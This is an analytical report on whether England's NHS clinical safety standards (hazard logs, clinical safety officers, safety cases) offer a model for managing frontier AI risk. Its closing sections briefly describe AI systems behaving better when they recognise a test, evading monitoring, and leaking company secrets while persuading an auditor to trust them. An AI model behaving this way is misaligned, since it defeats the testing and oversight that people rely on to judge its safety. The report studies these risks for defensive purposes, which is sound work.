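# The NHS clinical safety regime as a model for managing frontier AI risk

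## The NHS clinical safety regime and the case for applying it to frontier AI

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards meant to protect patients from faults in the software that staff use to care for them. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, the organisation that makes a health IT system. DCB0160 applies to the deployer, the hospital trust, general practice or other care organisation that uses it. The manufacturer and the deployer must each appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of the ways the system could harm patients, and explain in writing why it is safe enough to use. Health IT here includes patient records, prescribing systems and software that helps clinicians make decisions.

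The standards date from 2009, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* puts the number of safety officers trained since then in the thousands. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has no safety regime that old, but several duties under discussion for its developers are much like those the NHS already imposes. The NHS record bears mainly on whether those duties have worked in hospitals, which would not settle whether they would work for a model with no fixed purpose.

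### How software harms patients

A prescribing system harms patients indirectly, through what staff do, or fail to do, because of what they see on the screen.

Felicity, a four-year-old girl, received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting) on five occasions over one weekend. A later scan showed a new bleed in her brain. Her hospital trust had reconfigured an adult prescribing system for use with children. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, returned to the case in 2026. According to HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, the trust had no clear and shared understanding of the hazards the change introduced, so it did not guard against them properly.

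Nobody knows how common such cases are. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* (2021) cites an automated search of 13.7 million incident reports from England and Wales, covering more than a decade. The researchers tied 2,627 reports to failures in health IT, or about one in 5,200, and judged that three quarters of those were open to improvement. NHS England advises caution with these figures because staff under-report incidents and the reporting systems of the time captured little about software. The newer national reporting service includes questions about software, but when HSSIB searched it for incidents that staff attributed to electronic prescribing, it found 127 reports, many with questions left blank or text too vague to show what had gone wrong. A nurse who gives a wrong dose because of a drop-down menu will probably report the wrong dose and may never suspect the menu.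 The counts are therefore good evidence that the harm is real, but very weak evidence of how often it occurs.

### Where the two standards came from

In 2004 NHS Connecting for Health, the agency then computerising the NHS, looked for a safety standard for healthcare IT and found none. It borrowed the principles of IEC 61508, a generic engineering standard for safety-critical software, according to Health Business' *Safety first for NHS IT systems*. In 2009 the NHS adopted two standards of its own, now called DCB0129 and DCB0160. NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* gives their original names, DSCN 14/2009 and DSCN 18/2009, and traces their place in English law to the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, came out in 2018, when the NHS extended the standards to medical devices.

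Much of this regime overlaps with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Both require manufacturers to find hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, judge what remains, and keep watching once the product is in use. Manufacturers still have to meet both standards, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, an official source of advice for makers of health technology, because DCB0129 carries obligations that ISO 14971 does not fully cover, most obviously the need for a clinical safety officer.

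### The process from start to finish

Five terms are central to the regime. A hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient. Its risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. A control is any measure that removes the hazard or lowers the risk. The hazard log is the maintained record of all the hazards, with their causes, scores, controls and current status. The safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

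To follow DCB0160 when doing what Felicity's did, a hospital first nominates a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician trained in risk management. The officer then oversees a clinical risk management plan, which sets out who will do what and how much risk the hospital will accept. The hospital sets this limit before scoring the hazards because a team that sets it afterwards can choose one to fit the scores.

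Next the team defines what the system includes, who will use it, on which wards and for which patients. In this example, the team should mention children for the first time here, and that should prompt all the later steps.

The team then looks for hazards, usually in a workshop with the people who will use the software. They go through its functions one at a time and ask "what if?" NHS England points them to several established methods, including the Structured What-If Technique and fishbone diagrams, which trace a bad outcome back to its possible causes. One entry in our imaginary log might describe a child who receives many times the intended dose, with adult dose settings as a possible cause. The team scores this hazard for severity and likelihood. It then chooses controls, perhaps a hard limit on the dose per kilogram and a check by a children's pharmacist, and scores the hazard again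 to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

The safety case brings all this together, and a safety case report summarises it. NHS England wants the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and supported by evidence. Somebody must then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. NHS England staff told HSSIB that the officer's role is "articulating the risk", while the trust's executives decide whether to go ahead. Some people HSSIB spoke to found the boundary between the two roles somewhat unclear.

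The safety process continues after a system goes live. The hospital keeps a log of safety incidents, reassesses hazards as it learns from use, and should report problems to the manufacturer and the national reporting service. If the software or the group of patients it serves changes, the hospital revisits the hazard log. The process also covers decommissioning, because retiring a system creates new hazards. For instance, old records may be lost in the move to a new system.

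The manufacturer will already have followed the same steps under DCB0129, but for the product in general rather than for one hospital. A care organisation can ask for the resulting documents and should get them. It then has to understand the manufacturer's assessment and make its own, since the manufacturer cannot know how a particular ward works. In its 2021 strategy, NHS England went further and said that all these documents should be freely available and not treated as commercially sensitive, which would be an unusual rule for an AI company.

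### The review of 2024 to 2026

NHS England had promised in the same strategy to review the standards, and it began the review in December 2024. Its stated reasons then included the spread of electronic patient records, cyber threats and the clinical risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). By 2026 NHS England had added that the standards come from a time when suppliers designed, built and delivered a system in one long sequence, whereas many suppliers now release small changes continuously. It also said that machine learning, ambient voice tools and complex algorithms bring new kinds of risk that the current standards "do not adequately address".

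That admission is a reason for caution about applying the regime to frontier models, because the body that owns the standards doubts they are adequate even for AI already used in clinics.

Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All of the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They concluded that no existing standard could replace them, and participants widely supported tiers, with heavier duties for riskier products. They also identified gaps in the standards' coverage of AI governance, interactions between complex systems, work across organisational boundaries, and monitoring after release, and thought the means of checking compliance were too weak. Most participants work with the standards for a living and so have an interest in keeping them, which makes their criticisms stronger evidence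 than their conclusion that no existing standard could serve instead.

The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The original plan was to redraft DCB0129 after the focus groups and consult on the redraft, with DCB0160 to follow. Instead, NHS England consulted on both standards at once, without a redraft. The questionnaire has 41 questions, some as basic as whether other risk management standards should replace these two and whether the requirement for a clinical safety officer should remain. Respondents could propose new wording for requirements they wanted changed.

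The questionnaire includes only one question about AI, a yes-or-no question on whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. It is in the part about guidance and support, but NHS England expects any changes to the requirements to come from answers to an earlier part. AI could therefore be added to the guidance that accompanies the standards while the requirements stay largely unchanged.

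NHS England has promised a report on the responses, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some respondents have published their own submissions, including Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the campaigning organisation Patient Safety Learning. His submission, *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026), is one person's opinion, but he wants to keep the standards, which he calls the right instrument. He says that in practice they have shrunk to a documentation exercise that suppliers complete to satisfy procurement. His remedies include giving safety officers more time, authority and protection, and properly linking digital incidents to national learning.

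### Three claims about frontier AI

Frontier developers rely mainly on two kinds of document, frontier safety frameworks and system cards. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by the time a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the tests the company ran on it and the results.

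Together these serve some of the functions of a safety case, an idea that AI researchers have already adopted, largely from older engineering fields. Nobody seems to have proposed the NHS regime itself as the model for frontier AI. However, three of its other elements have counterparts in AI policy, and each supports a claim that the NHS record can help to test.

The first claim is that developers should keep a hazard log for the whole life of a system. A system card mostly describes a model as it stood around release. Later findings may appear in an incident report, a blog post or the next model's card, and outsiders cannot easily follow one hazard through all of them. In a hazard log, each entry stays open until somebody closes it and gives a reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes close to this, as it asks organisations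 to have ways of tracking known risks over time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks its signatories to keep their reports on the riskiest models up to date. Developers may also have internal risk registers that outsiders cannot see.

A hazard log depends on reports of problems reaching the people who maintain it. In some hospitals, staff choosing a patient's allergy from an alphabetical list picked penicillamine, a different drug, when they meant penicillin. Some patients with a penicillin allergy then received penicillin-based antibiotics, and at least one death followed. HSSIB notes that a hospital pharmacist had reported the problem in 2019, but the national alert did not come until 2025.

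The second claim is that a named officer should have to approve the safety documents. The hope is that someone whose name is on the approval will ask harder questions than a committee would, and that staff with concerns will know whom to tell. Anthropic has created a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee its own framework. Signatories to the EU code are expected to allocate responsibility for severe risks within the company, which is a looser requirement. The NHS officer is also a registered clinician who answers to a professional regulator, and AI safety has no such profession yet.

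The third claim is that developer and deployer should each carry a defined share of the responsibility. The EU's AI Act (2024) already gives separate duties to "providers" and "deployers", and requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on those models. There is decent evidence from hospitals that deployers affect how safe a system is. HSSIB reports that a national testing programme compared trusts using the same manufacturer's prescribing software and found that how well the software caught dangerous prescriptions varied markedly between them. Local set-up and upkeep mattered more than the manufacturer's design.

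Dividing duties can also leave nobody responsible for a hazard. *Emily Harkleroad* (Sutton, 2024) describes an emergency department in Durham where clinicians could no longer see at a glance which patients were most urgent after new software was introduced. They complained and were told that the system did not have that function. Sutton, the assistant coroner, was investigating the death of a 31-year-old woman after delays in her treatment. She did not find that the software had caused the death, but she saw a risk to future patients and sent her report to both the hospital trust and the supplier.

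That case involved one hospital, one supplier and one screen. DCB0160 also relies on a care organisation that knows its patients and wants them to get well. The developer of a general-purpose model may have many deployers, most of whom it knows little about, and they put the model to uses it never listed. Some of the worst hazards in the frontier frameworks, such as help with a biological weapon, would fall on people who never used the product, and the user might be the one causing the harm.

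## Appointing a safety officer

DCB0129 and DCB0160 contain the same four requirements for the clinical safety officer. The officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician (2.3.1), hold current registration with an appropriate professional body (2.3.2), know about risk management and how it applies to clinical work (2.3.3), and make sure that the organisation follows its own risk management process (2.3.4). Section 3 of each standard also requires the officer to approve the main documents: the risk management plan, the hazard log and the safety case reports.

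An organisation can meet all of these requirements with an officer who has very little time or influence. Neither standard sets minimum hours, and although top management must provide sufficient resources, the standards do not quantify "sufficient". Neither standard mentions seniority, although NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* tells both manufacturers and care organisations to nominate a "senior clinician". Nothing protects the officer's independence, so an officer may report to a manager who wants the system released quickly. The officer also has no power to stop a release. If the officer refuses to approve the safety case report, the organisation would breach the standard by going ahead, but top management makes that decision.

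This weakness matters when hospitals buy software. Some manufacturers would not share their safety documents before the hospital signed a contract, citing confidentiality or intellectual property. Staff told HSSIB that the problem was "often left to local CSOs to try and overcome". One officer said that hospitals often have no leverage once they have paid. An officer therefore needs executives' backing before the hospital signs, while the manufacturer still has something to lose by refusing.

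At least one rule makes it hard for manufacturers to avoid appointing a safety officer. Under one of its supplier frameworks, NHS England will not award compliance with the clinical safety standard to a supplier that has no officer in place. However, the rule does not affect how many hours the officer works.

### How much time officers have

The most detailed evidence comes from *Unfit for the future?*, which Roy-Highley and colleagues published in *BMJ Innovations* in August 2026. It reuses a 2025 survey by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, reported in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. For that survey, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the bodies that plan and pay for local services) and found that most of the software in use had no documented safety assurance. To find out why, Roy-Highley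 and colleagues sorted the written comments in the replies by theme. They also added previously unpublished figures on officers' time.

Of the 211 organisations that replied, 163 gave their safety officers' hours, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. On average, each had the equivalent of about one full-time officer, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at integrated care boards. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* gives a median of 1.0, so a few large teams do not explain the average.

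The average trust in the 2025 survey reported 107 systems in use, or roughly 80 for each full-time officer. A full set of safety documents for one product runs to around 35,000 words, according to *The Clinical Safety Officer*, a guide from Safehand, a consultancy that supplies officers for hire. Many systems need far less, and an old, stable one may need only upkeep, but one person still could not do the work properly for 80 systems.

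The real capacity is probably lower. The written comments suggested officers usually did the work alongside other substantial duties, and 22 organisations could not say how much time anyone spent on it. Eleven had made it part of a senior leader's job, such as associate medical director, chief clinical information officer or chief nurse. The researchers accept that this might make safety more visible, but object that such people have "the least available time to undertake it" and little chance to build experience.

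Thirty-seven organisations claimed a legal exemption from answering the original request. Most said answering would take too much time or money, usually because the information was hard to access or because they had no central register of their software. An organisation without such a register is unlikely to have an officer overseeing all of its software. Others cited the exemptions for preventing crime or for health and safety. The researchers took this as a sign that these organisations had fundamentally misunderstood clinical safety.

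From the comments the researchers drew four causes of poor compliance:

- Staff do not understand the standards well.
- Governance and oversight are immature.
- The processes for assuring software do not work.
- Organisations treat the officer's role as an extra duty for somebody who already has a job, when it should be a professional post.

Each cause makes the others worse. A hospital that is unsure which software the standards cover is less likely to keep track of all its software, and then tends to assess a system only after something has gone wrong. The researchers call the present workforce "structurally incapable" of the continuous risk management the standards require. They want a formal career path for safety officers, with tiers based on competence.

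The figures on hours are more convincing than the account of causes. The researchers acknowledge that written comments on a freedom of information request are weak evidence, because nobody could ask a follow-up question. The comments cannot show that a hospital with twice the officer time would comply more. The study also left out general practice and adult social care, where there are probably fewer officers. At least two of the people who wrote the 2025 survey, Oskrochi and Keith Grimes, have commercial interests in clinical safety services, so they stand to gain if the NHS decides it needs more officers.

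Other sources agree that officers are short of time. HSSIB, which has no commercial interest in the matter, found that officers may lack adequate resources, that trusts struggled to release clinicians for software projects, and that job cuts had affected digital staff. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of officers by the CSO Council, a network of safety officers. Respondents reported too little capacity, too little support from senior leaders, and pressure to finish quickly, which can turn the work into box-ticking. Clough, a council member, says in Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* that some organisations have had no officer at all.

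### Twelve hours of training

Officers typically get 9 to 12 hours of instruction before they qualify, much of it through online modules they complete alone. Oskrochi and colleagues base that estimate on their own practice, not on measurement. They think this training leaves inexperienced officers poorly placed to challenge senior people during a procurement or a rush to finish a product.

North Central London ICB arranges training for safety officers, but its *Digital clinical safety case report training for practices* warns general practices that the face-to-face practitioner course will not prepare somebody to do the job "in isolation". It says newly trained officers also need exposure to real hazards and should work with others on shared hazard logs. Officers do not have to take the NHS course. Safehand, which runs its own courses, points out that the standards require competence but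 do not specify how an officer acquires it. Two officers may therefore have very different abilities, and a hospital has no easy way to tell which is more competent.

In its 2021 strategy, NHS England planned to train more than 200 new officers and teach the basics to over 1,000 other staff. More recently, it told HSSIB that it was moving officer training from a national programme to regional digital skills networks, with a formal curriculum and perhaps accreditation. Accreditation would at least give employers something to check. Officers also need time to continue training after the course, a point *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) makes after NHS England wrote to clinicians about software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. According to the paper, many clinicians had not known they had legal duties when they used such tools.

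The 2026 consultation reopened the question of who may be an officer. NHS England asked whether experienced people who are not registered health or care professionals should be able to qualify, either with extra training or under a registered professional's supervision. It also asked what the minimum qualifications should be, and the options included a formal qualification in risk management, experience with healthcare technology and a duty to keep learning. It listed protected time among the kinds of support officers might need.

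All three questions, like the one about AI, are in the part of the questionnaire that is unlikely to change the requirements. The part that could change them asks only whether to keep the officer role, whether to define it further and whether to add a supporting role. So even if most respondents want officers to have protected time, the outcome may be advice that recommends it without giving officers a right to it.

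### Who should hold the post

The strongest reason to require a clinician is that a clinician has something to lose. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), written by a clinician, says that having to approve the documents adds a "very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes officers think hard about a product that looks risky. A clinician also knows how a ward works at night, when staff may not use the software as its designers expected.

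New officers usually lack safety engineering skills. Safehand's guide says that a surgeon acting as officer should be as confident writing a safety case as repairing a hernia, but officers receive only twelve hours of training, which no hospital would accept as preparation for hernia surgery. The registration rule is also broad. NHS England counts social workers as eligible, so under the rule a social worker could approve the safety case for an intensive care prescribing system if the hospital judged their experience suitable.

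The AI and Digital Regulations Service explains that ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires an appropriate clinical professional on the risk management team rather than a safety officer. An engineer could therefore lead the work with clinicians on the team, which may well be the better arrangement in a software company. A hospital has more reason to want a clinician in charge, because many of its hazards come from how its staff work.

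Safehand advises against choosing as safety officer a medical director who can spare half an hour a week. It prefers that the medical director represent top management and somebody closer to the daily work serve as officer. In the *BMJ Innovations* study, 11 organisations did the opposite and made the role part of a leader's job.

Requiring safety officers to work full time might not ensure that they do, because a similar requirement for a related role has not always been met. NHS England's *Identifying patient safety specialists* (2020) told every NHS organisation to appoint specialists "working full time on patient safety". Patient Safety Learning's *A formative evaluation* (2024) reports that 38% of the specialists later surveyed had no formally allocated time for the role, and that 37%, possibly including some of the same people, were the only specialist in their organisation. THIS Institute's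 *The patient safety specialist role* reports that some organisations created full-time or nearly full-time posts by appointing people at the lower end of the relevant pay band. If the same trade-off holds for safety officers, hospitals will often have to choose between seniority and time. Time looks like the better choice, provided the officer can reach an executive when it matters.

Small companies have good reason to hire an officer from outside because the workload is uneven. Safehand describes officers who work half a day to a day a week, are very busy just before a launch, and may need only a day a month once the system is stable. It also argues that outside officers are more independent than newly trained employees, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. A contractor whose client can end the contract next month may find it harder to refuse approval than an employee with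 job security.

Oskrochi and colleagues suggest the data protection officer, whom privacy law requires many organisations to appoint, as a better model of independence. In the UK, the employer may not tell this officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. The standards give clinical safety officers no such protection, whether they are employees or contractors.

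If an organisation has only one safety officer, the safety work may also stop when that person goes on holiday or changes jobs. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 3* (2025) objects that the standards rely on the officer to see that people follow the process and do not require top management to govern it, which it calls "a poor substitute for formal governance arrangements". However, HSSIB found that the team that chooses a prescribing system is usually temporary and breaks up once the system is in. Without an officer, there might be nobody left who remembered why the hospital accepted a hazard. A small permanent team with one named lead would cover absences and departures and retain this knowledge, but few NHS organisations have the staff for it.

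### The equivalent posts at frontier developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest counterpart to the NHS role. Under version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the officer oversees how staff carry out the policy and checks whether they have enough resources. The officer also approves decisions to train or release models, based on assessments of their capabilities and safeguards. The officer and the chief executive make the hardest judgements together. Staff can report possible breaches to the officer, who must promptly tell the board about any that pose a material risk of catastrophe.

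On paper this is far more power than an NHS officer has. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder can easily get a meeting with the chief executive. But Kaplan, like the chief nurses and medical directors in the NHS study, had another demanding job. He also had a conflict of interest that most of them did not, because he led research at, and owned part of, the company whose models he had to judge.

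OpenAI has a dedicated job for this, with less formal power. The head of preparedness leads the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. So the head of preparedness, much like an NHS officer, prepares the case and somebody else makes the decision.

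OpenAI advertised the post at the end of 2025 with a salary of $555,000 plus shares, and hired someone from Anthropic to fill it in early 2026. Pay was evidently not the obstacle it is in the NHS, but keeping someone in the post may have been. The first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in mid-2024, less than a year after OpenAI announced the team.

xAI divides the work by hazard. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) provides for "risk owners", with a separate one for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Each is responsible for reducing the risk in that area. The framework contains little about their hours, their reporting line or what they can block, which are much the same gaps as in the NHS standards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on councils of senior staff and did not name a single officer.

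The EU code of practice is more specific than the NHS standards about resources. Its signatories commit to giving the people responsible for severe risks suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code also separates the people who manage a risk from those who check that the management is working, a distinction that Anthropic's arrangement blurs. Still, a written promise of resources may be worth little, as many of the patient safety specialists found. A developer could make its promise easier to check by publishing the hours its officer spends on the role and the officer's other jobs.

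### Competence without a licence

The lack of a licensed AI safety profession does not rule out a role like the NHS's, because no profession licenses clinical safety officers either. A doctor's registration shows that she is fit to practise medicine, and the safety part of the job rests on the short training already described. Since 2009 the NHS has in effect relied on the standing its officers have from other professions. An AI company would find it harder to find an outside body that could discipline an officer for approving something indefensible.

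Oskrochi and colleagues say that effective safety officers understand the technology, have enough clinical experience to foresee how it will affect the way people work, and are confident enough to challenge senior decision-makers. For AI, understanding the technology includes knowing how safety tests can give misleading results. If a model fails to give useful help with a biological weapon during a test, the officer has to judge whether it lacks the ability or whether the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. The officer also needs a safety engineer's skill at finding the weak step in an argument, which can be learned in nuclear power or aviation as well as in AI.

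Practical experience is the hardest qualification to carry over to frontier AI, because a general-purpose model has no single setting, such as a hospital ward, that an officer could know well. One officer could not be expert in every hazard in a frontier framework. A virologist may be the best person to judge a biological hazard but would be little use on cyberattacks. It would make more sense to assign each severe hazard to a specialist, as xAI's framework does, and have one officer decide whether the specialists' arguments are coherent. Oskrochi and colleagues make a similar proposal for the NHS, that only more experienced officers should assess the more complex products.

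If the officer doesn't need a licence, somebody still has to check that they are competent. A developer could publish the qualifications it requires, and outside experts could review a sample of the documents the officer has approved. The review is worth more, because a person with excellent qualifications can still approve a poor safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues note that the NHS standards provide no way to audit the quality of safety cases, so developers would have to look elsewhere for a model of this review.

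Confidence in a safety officer depends partly on what happens to officers who say no. An NHS officer who falls out with a hospital over a safety case can usually return to clinical work, at the same hospital or another. An AI officer with the right knowledge could work for only a handful of frontier companies, and probably holds shares in the current employer. Rules like those for data protection officers would help, especially if only the board could remove the officer, but they would do little about the officer's financial interest in the company.

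## Defining the system and recording its hazards

After appointing an officer, the manufacturer or care organisation defines the system's clinical scope, intended use, users and setting (requirement 4.2 of each standard). The team then identifies the known and foreseeable hazards of that intended use "in both normal and fault conditions" (requirement 4.3). For example, a prescribing system might lose an allergy record when a server fails, or offer adult doses for a child while working as designed.

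*Clinical Safety Case Report* (Harris, 2020) defines the scope of an NHS Digital technical guide for connecting the triage systems that urgent care services use to decide how soon a patient needs care and where. The guide covers one patient at a time, by phone, online or in person. Harris notes that some users will be patients or staff without clinical training, who are less likely to notice bad advice. A table lists what is out of scope and why. For example, it excludes the decision software's clinical content, which is the supplier's responsibility, and the servers, which are the responsibility of whoever hosts the software. Incidents with an unknown number of casualties are also excluded, but the table lists nobody else who should assess their risk.

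People can still use a system outside its written scope. The NHS's Core Information Standard specifies what a care record shared between organisations should contain, and the standard's safety team logged 37 hazards. Hazard 25 in the NHS's *Residual Hazard Risk Assessment* is that somebody uses the standard outside its scope. The team had assessed only a read-only record of what other systems supply, so its safety argument would not hold if staff treated the record as the single source of truth. The team rated this risk as undesirable even with controls in place.

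### The fields of a log entry

The NHS's *Clinical Risk Evaluation and Clinical Risk Control* lists the 12 fields in the Core Information Standard's hazard log, which is a spreadsheet. The table below arranges the published account of hazard 30 under the main fields, without the scores.

| Field | Hazard 30 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Errors in patient data in connected systems |
| Possible causes | Duplicate, missing or out-of-date records; identifiers that differ between systems; local authorities' trouble tracing NHS numbers |
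| Potential clinical impact | Staff cannot identify the patient, or mistake one patient for another |
| Existing controls | Identity details come from established sources, such as the national demographics service |
| Proposed controls | Further measures for each organisation to add when it sets up the record |
| Owner of the remaining risk | The care organisation |
| Status | Transferred to those who build the standard into a record system, with the risk still undesirable |

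Separate fields for existing and proposed controls make it harder for a team to take credit for a check that nobody has built, and the owner field shows who has to build it. The *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019), from the same standards body, has a similar entry about misidentified patients. That entry proposes linking systems to the national demographics service and encouraging clinicians to use it. But the standard's log has no separate fields for existing controls, owner or status, so a reader cannot tell who is responsible for these measures or whether anyone has carried them out.

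Sometimes a team can remove a hazard altogether. An early design of the Core Information Standard gave care home staff a filtered view of the record, and hazard 34 was that the view might leave out something important. After consultation the designers dropped the filtered views, and the team counted the hazard as controlled.

Teams also have to distinguish hazards from their causes. For *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* (2017), Habli, White and colleagues held workshops with 34 people, mostly clinicians and engineers, and reviewed 20 NHS safety cases. Some of the hazards they saw were technical failures, such as "network unavailability", with no indication of how they could harm a patient. Others, such as "wrong prescription", were too general to help anyone on a particular ward.

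Harris avoids both problems by defining hazards at the point where they reach the patient. This leaves only seven hazards, each with many causes. For instance, absent or incomplete triage could result from a failed message, missing decision rules or a malicious attack, so fixing the messages alone would not close the entry.

### How teams look for hazards

Most teams start with a workshop. The first one for the Core Information Standard brought together a GP, three nurses and a patient adviser for five hours. The NHS also drew on expert meetings and a consultation survey of 1,000 people. In 2020 the team consulted again, with advisers from social care and care homes, and added six hazards. The workshop for the referral standard was a 90-minute online meeting of three GPs. They already had a draft adapted from another project's log, and other clinicians, patients and suppliers contributed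 through a wider consultation.

What-if workshops and failure mode analysis both examine the work one step at a time, so both depend on a good list of steps. In failure mode analysis, the team lists the ways each step could fail, scores them, and looks for the causes of the worst.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other hazardous industries, starts from the losses people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get. They then look for ways each control action could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four such ways: nobody takes the action, somebody takes it when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

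On a children's ward, one control action might be a pharmacist's check on a dose. The check would be unsafe if it never happened, if the pharmacist approved a wrong dose, or if the answer came after the nurse had given the drug. The analysts would then ask why the answer might be late. Requests might wait in a queue at weekends even though the pharmacist is careful and the software works, and a team looking only for broken parts could easily miss that cause.

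Habli and colleagues found that NHS teams identified hazards mostly through what-if questions and stories about how people would use the software. Engineers were more comfortable imagining hazards that had not yet happened, while clinicians concentrated on problems they had already encountered. Under UK government guidance for defence projects, a hazard log should include conceivable accidents as well as past ones, so a workshop needs both approaches.

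Many care organisations adopted the manufacturer's log, often at the last minute, without making the changes their own wards needed. One participant described the hazards as "generic, often lifted from other documents". Three of the four researchers worked at NHS Digital, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The participants wanted the NHS to publish anonymised hazard logs, which would help teams learn from each other but might also make copying easier.

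### How much these methods miss

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared what-if questions with failure mode analysis as ways to find risks at a London service for patients taking the anticoagulant warfarin. They formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and gave both the same diagram of the service's tasks. The what-if group found 61 risks in two hours, and the failure mode group found 72 in six hours. Only 17 of the 61 had a full match on the other list, and another 11 had a partial match. Of the 12 risks that the failure mode group took forward with the highest rating, none had a full match on the what-if list and seven had no match.

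Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging one catch and counting how many tagged animals are in the next. Potts and colleagues applied the same method to the two lists and estimated that the service had about 190 risks. The groups had found roughly 110 between them, so by this estimate about 80 risks were on neither list.

The true number could well be higher. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent and that every risk is equally easy to spot, but the groups shared facilitators and a diagram, and obvious risks are likely to end up on both lists. Both problems increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. However, nine of the ten participants wanted more time, and longer workshops would probably have found more of the missing risks.

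Both lists also largely left out communication with other services, particularly GPs, which the service already knew from earlier incident investigations was a key problem. Neither group mentioned the safe handling of needles, or the chance that a patient's paper record might not match the electronic one.

Potts and colleagues trace much of this to the scope. The diagram covered only the tasks the service controlled, so it left out the handovers to GPs. They advise teams to record concerns that seem out of scope and review them regularly. NHS England is now asking whether the standards should extend to connections with third-party systems, where similar gaps are likely.

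The study covered only one clinic and ten people, and the groups had different members and amounts of time as well as different methods. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two groups applied failure mode analysis to the same process and only a few risks appeared on both lists. Even a team that does the work properly should therefore expect its hazard log to be incomplete.

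The evidence for STPA is thinner. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement with hindsight, and it does not show how many defects the engineers missed.

### Hazards that the NHS definition leaves out

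The developer of a general-purpose model can list the tasks it has tested and the uses it forbids, but not everything customers will do with the model. It could enter "any lawful task" as the intended use on an NHS form, but that would be too broad for a hazard workshop to start from.

The definition of a hazard is also a problem, because it covers harm to patients from the intended use. Someone who gets a model's help with a weapon is not using it as the developer intended, and the model may have no fault in the ordinary sense. Health IT teams consider attackers, but not consistently. Harris treats a malicious attack as one cause of absent triage. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) excludes security and privacy issues from the clinical risk process and sends them to other departments. In its consultation, NHS England asks which cybersecurity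 risks need clinical assurance and offers options such as data breaches, long outages and attacks through a supplier. In all of these the software or its data is the target, so none covers a person using working software to hurt somebody else.

The NHS approach is better at covering people who are not users. Patients rarely operate the prescribing system that might harm them, so the standards already protect third parties. But a hospital knows who its patients are and can invite one to a workshop, while the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack could be anyone.

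Requirement 4.3 also assumes that software behaves in use much as it did in testing, unless something breaks or the conditions change. An AI model might recognise a test and behave better during it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring as the three components of the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The team could list evasion as a cause in the log, but would then have to mark every control whose only evidence is a test that the model might have recognised.

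The split between manufacturer and deployer fits poorly when a frontier developer uses a new model internally before releasing it to customers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, are especially worried about this stage because the model may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and evaluate it. A hazard log that began at release would start too late to cover this internal use.

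### Published hazard analyses of frontier AI

Developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks as ways of finding hazards, but Mylius found no systematic method there. He tried STPA on an AI agent that does research inside its developer, focusing on the danger that it would leak company secrets. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt but delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish important work, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the person who audits its work to trust something suspicious.

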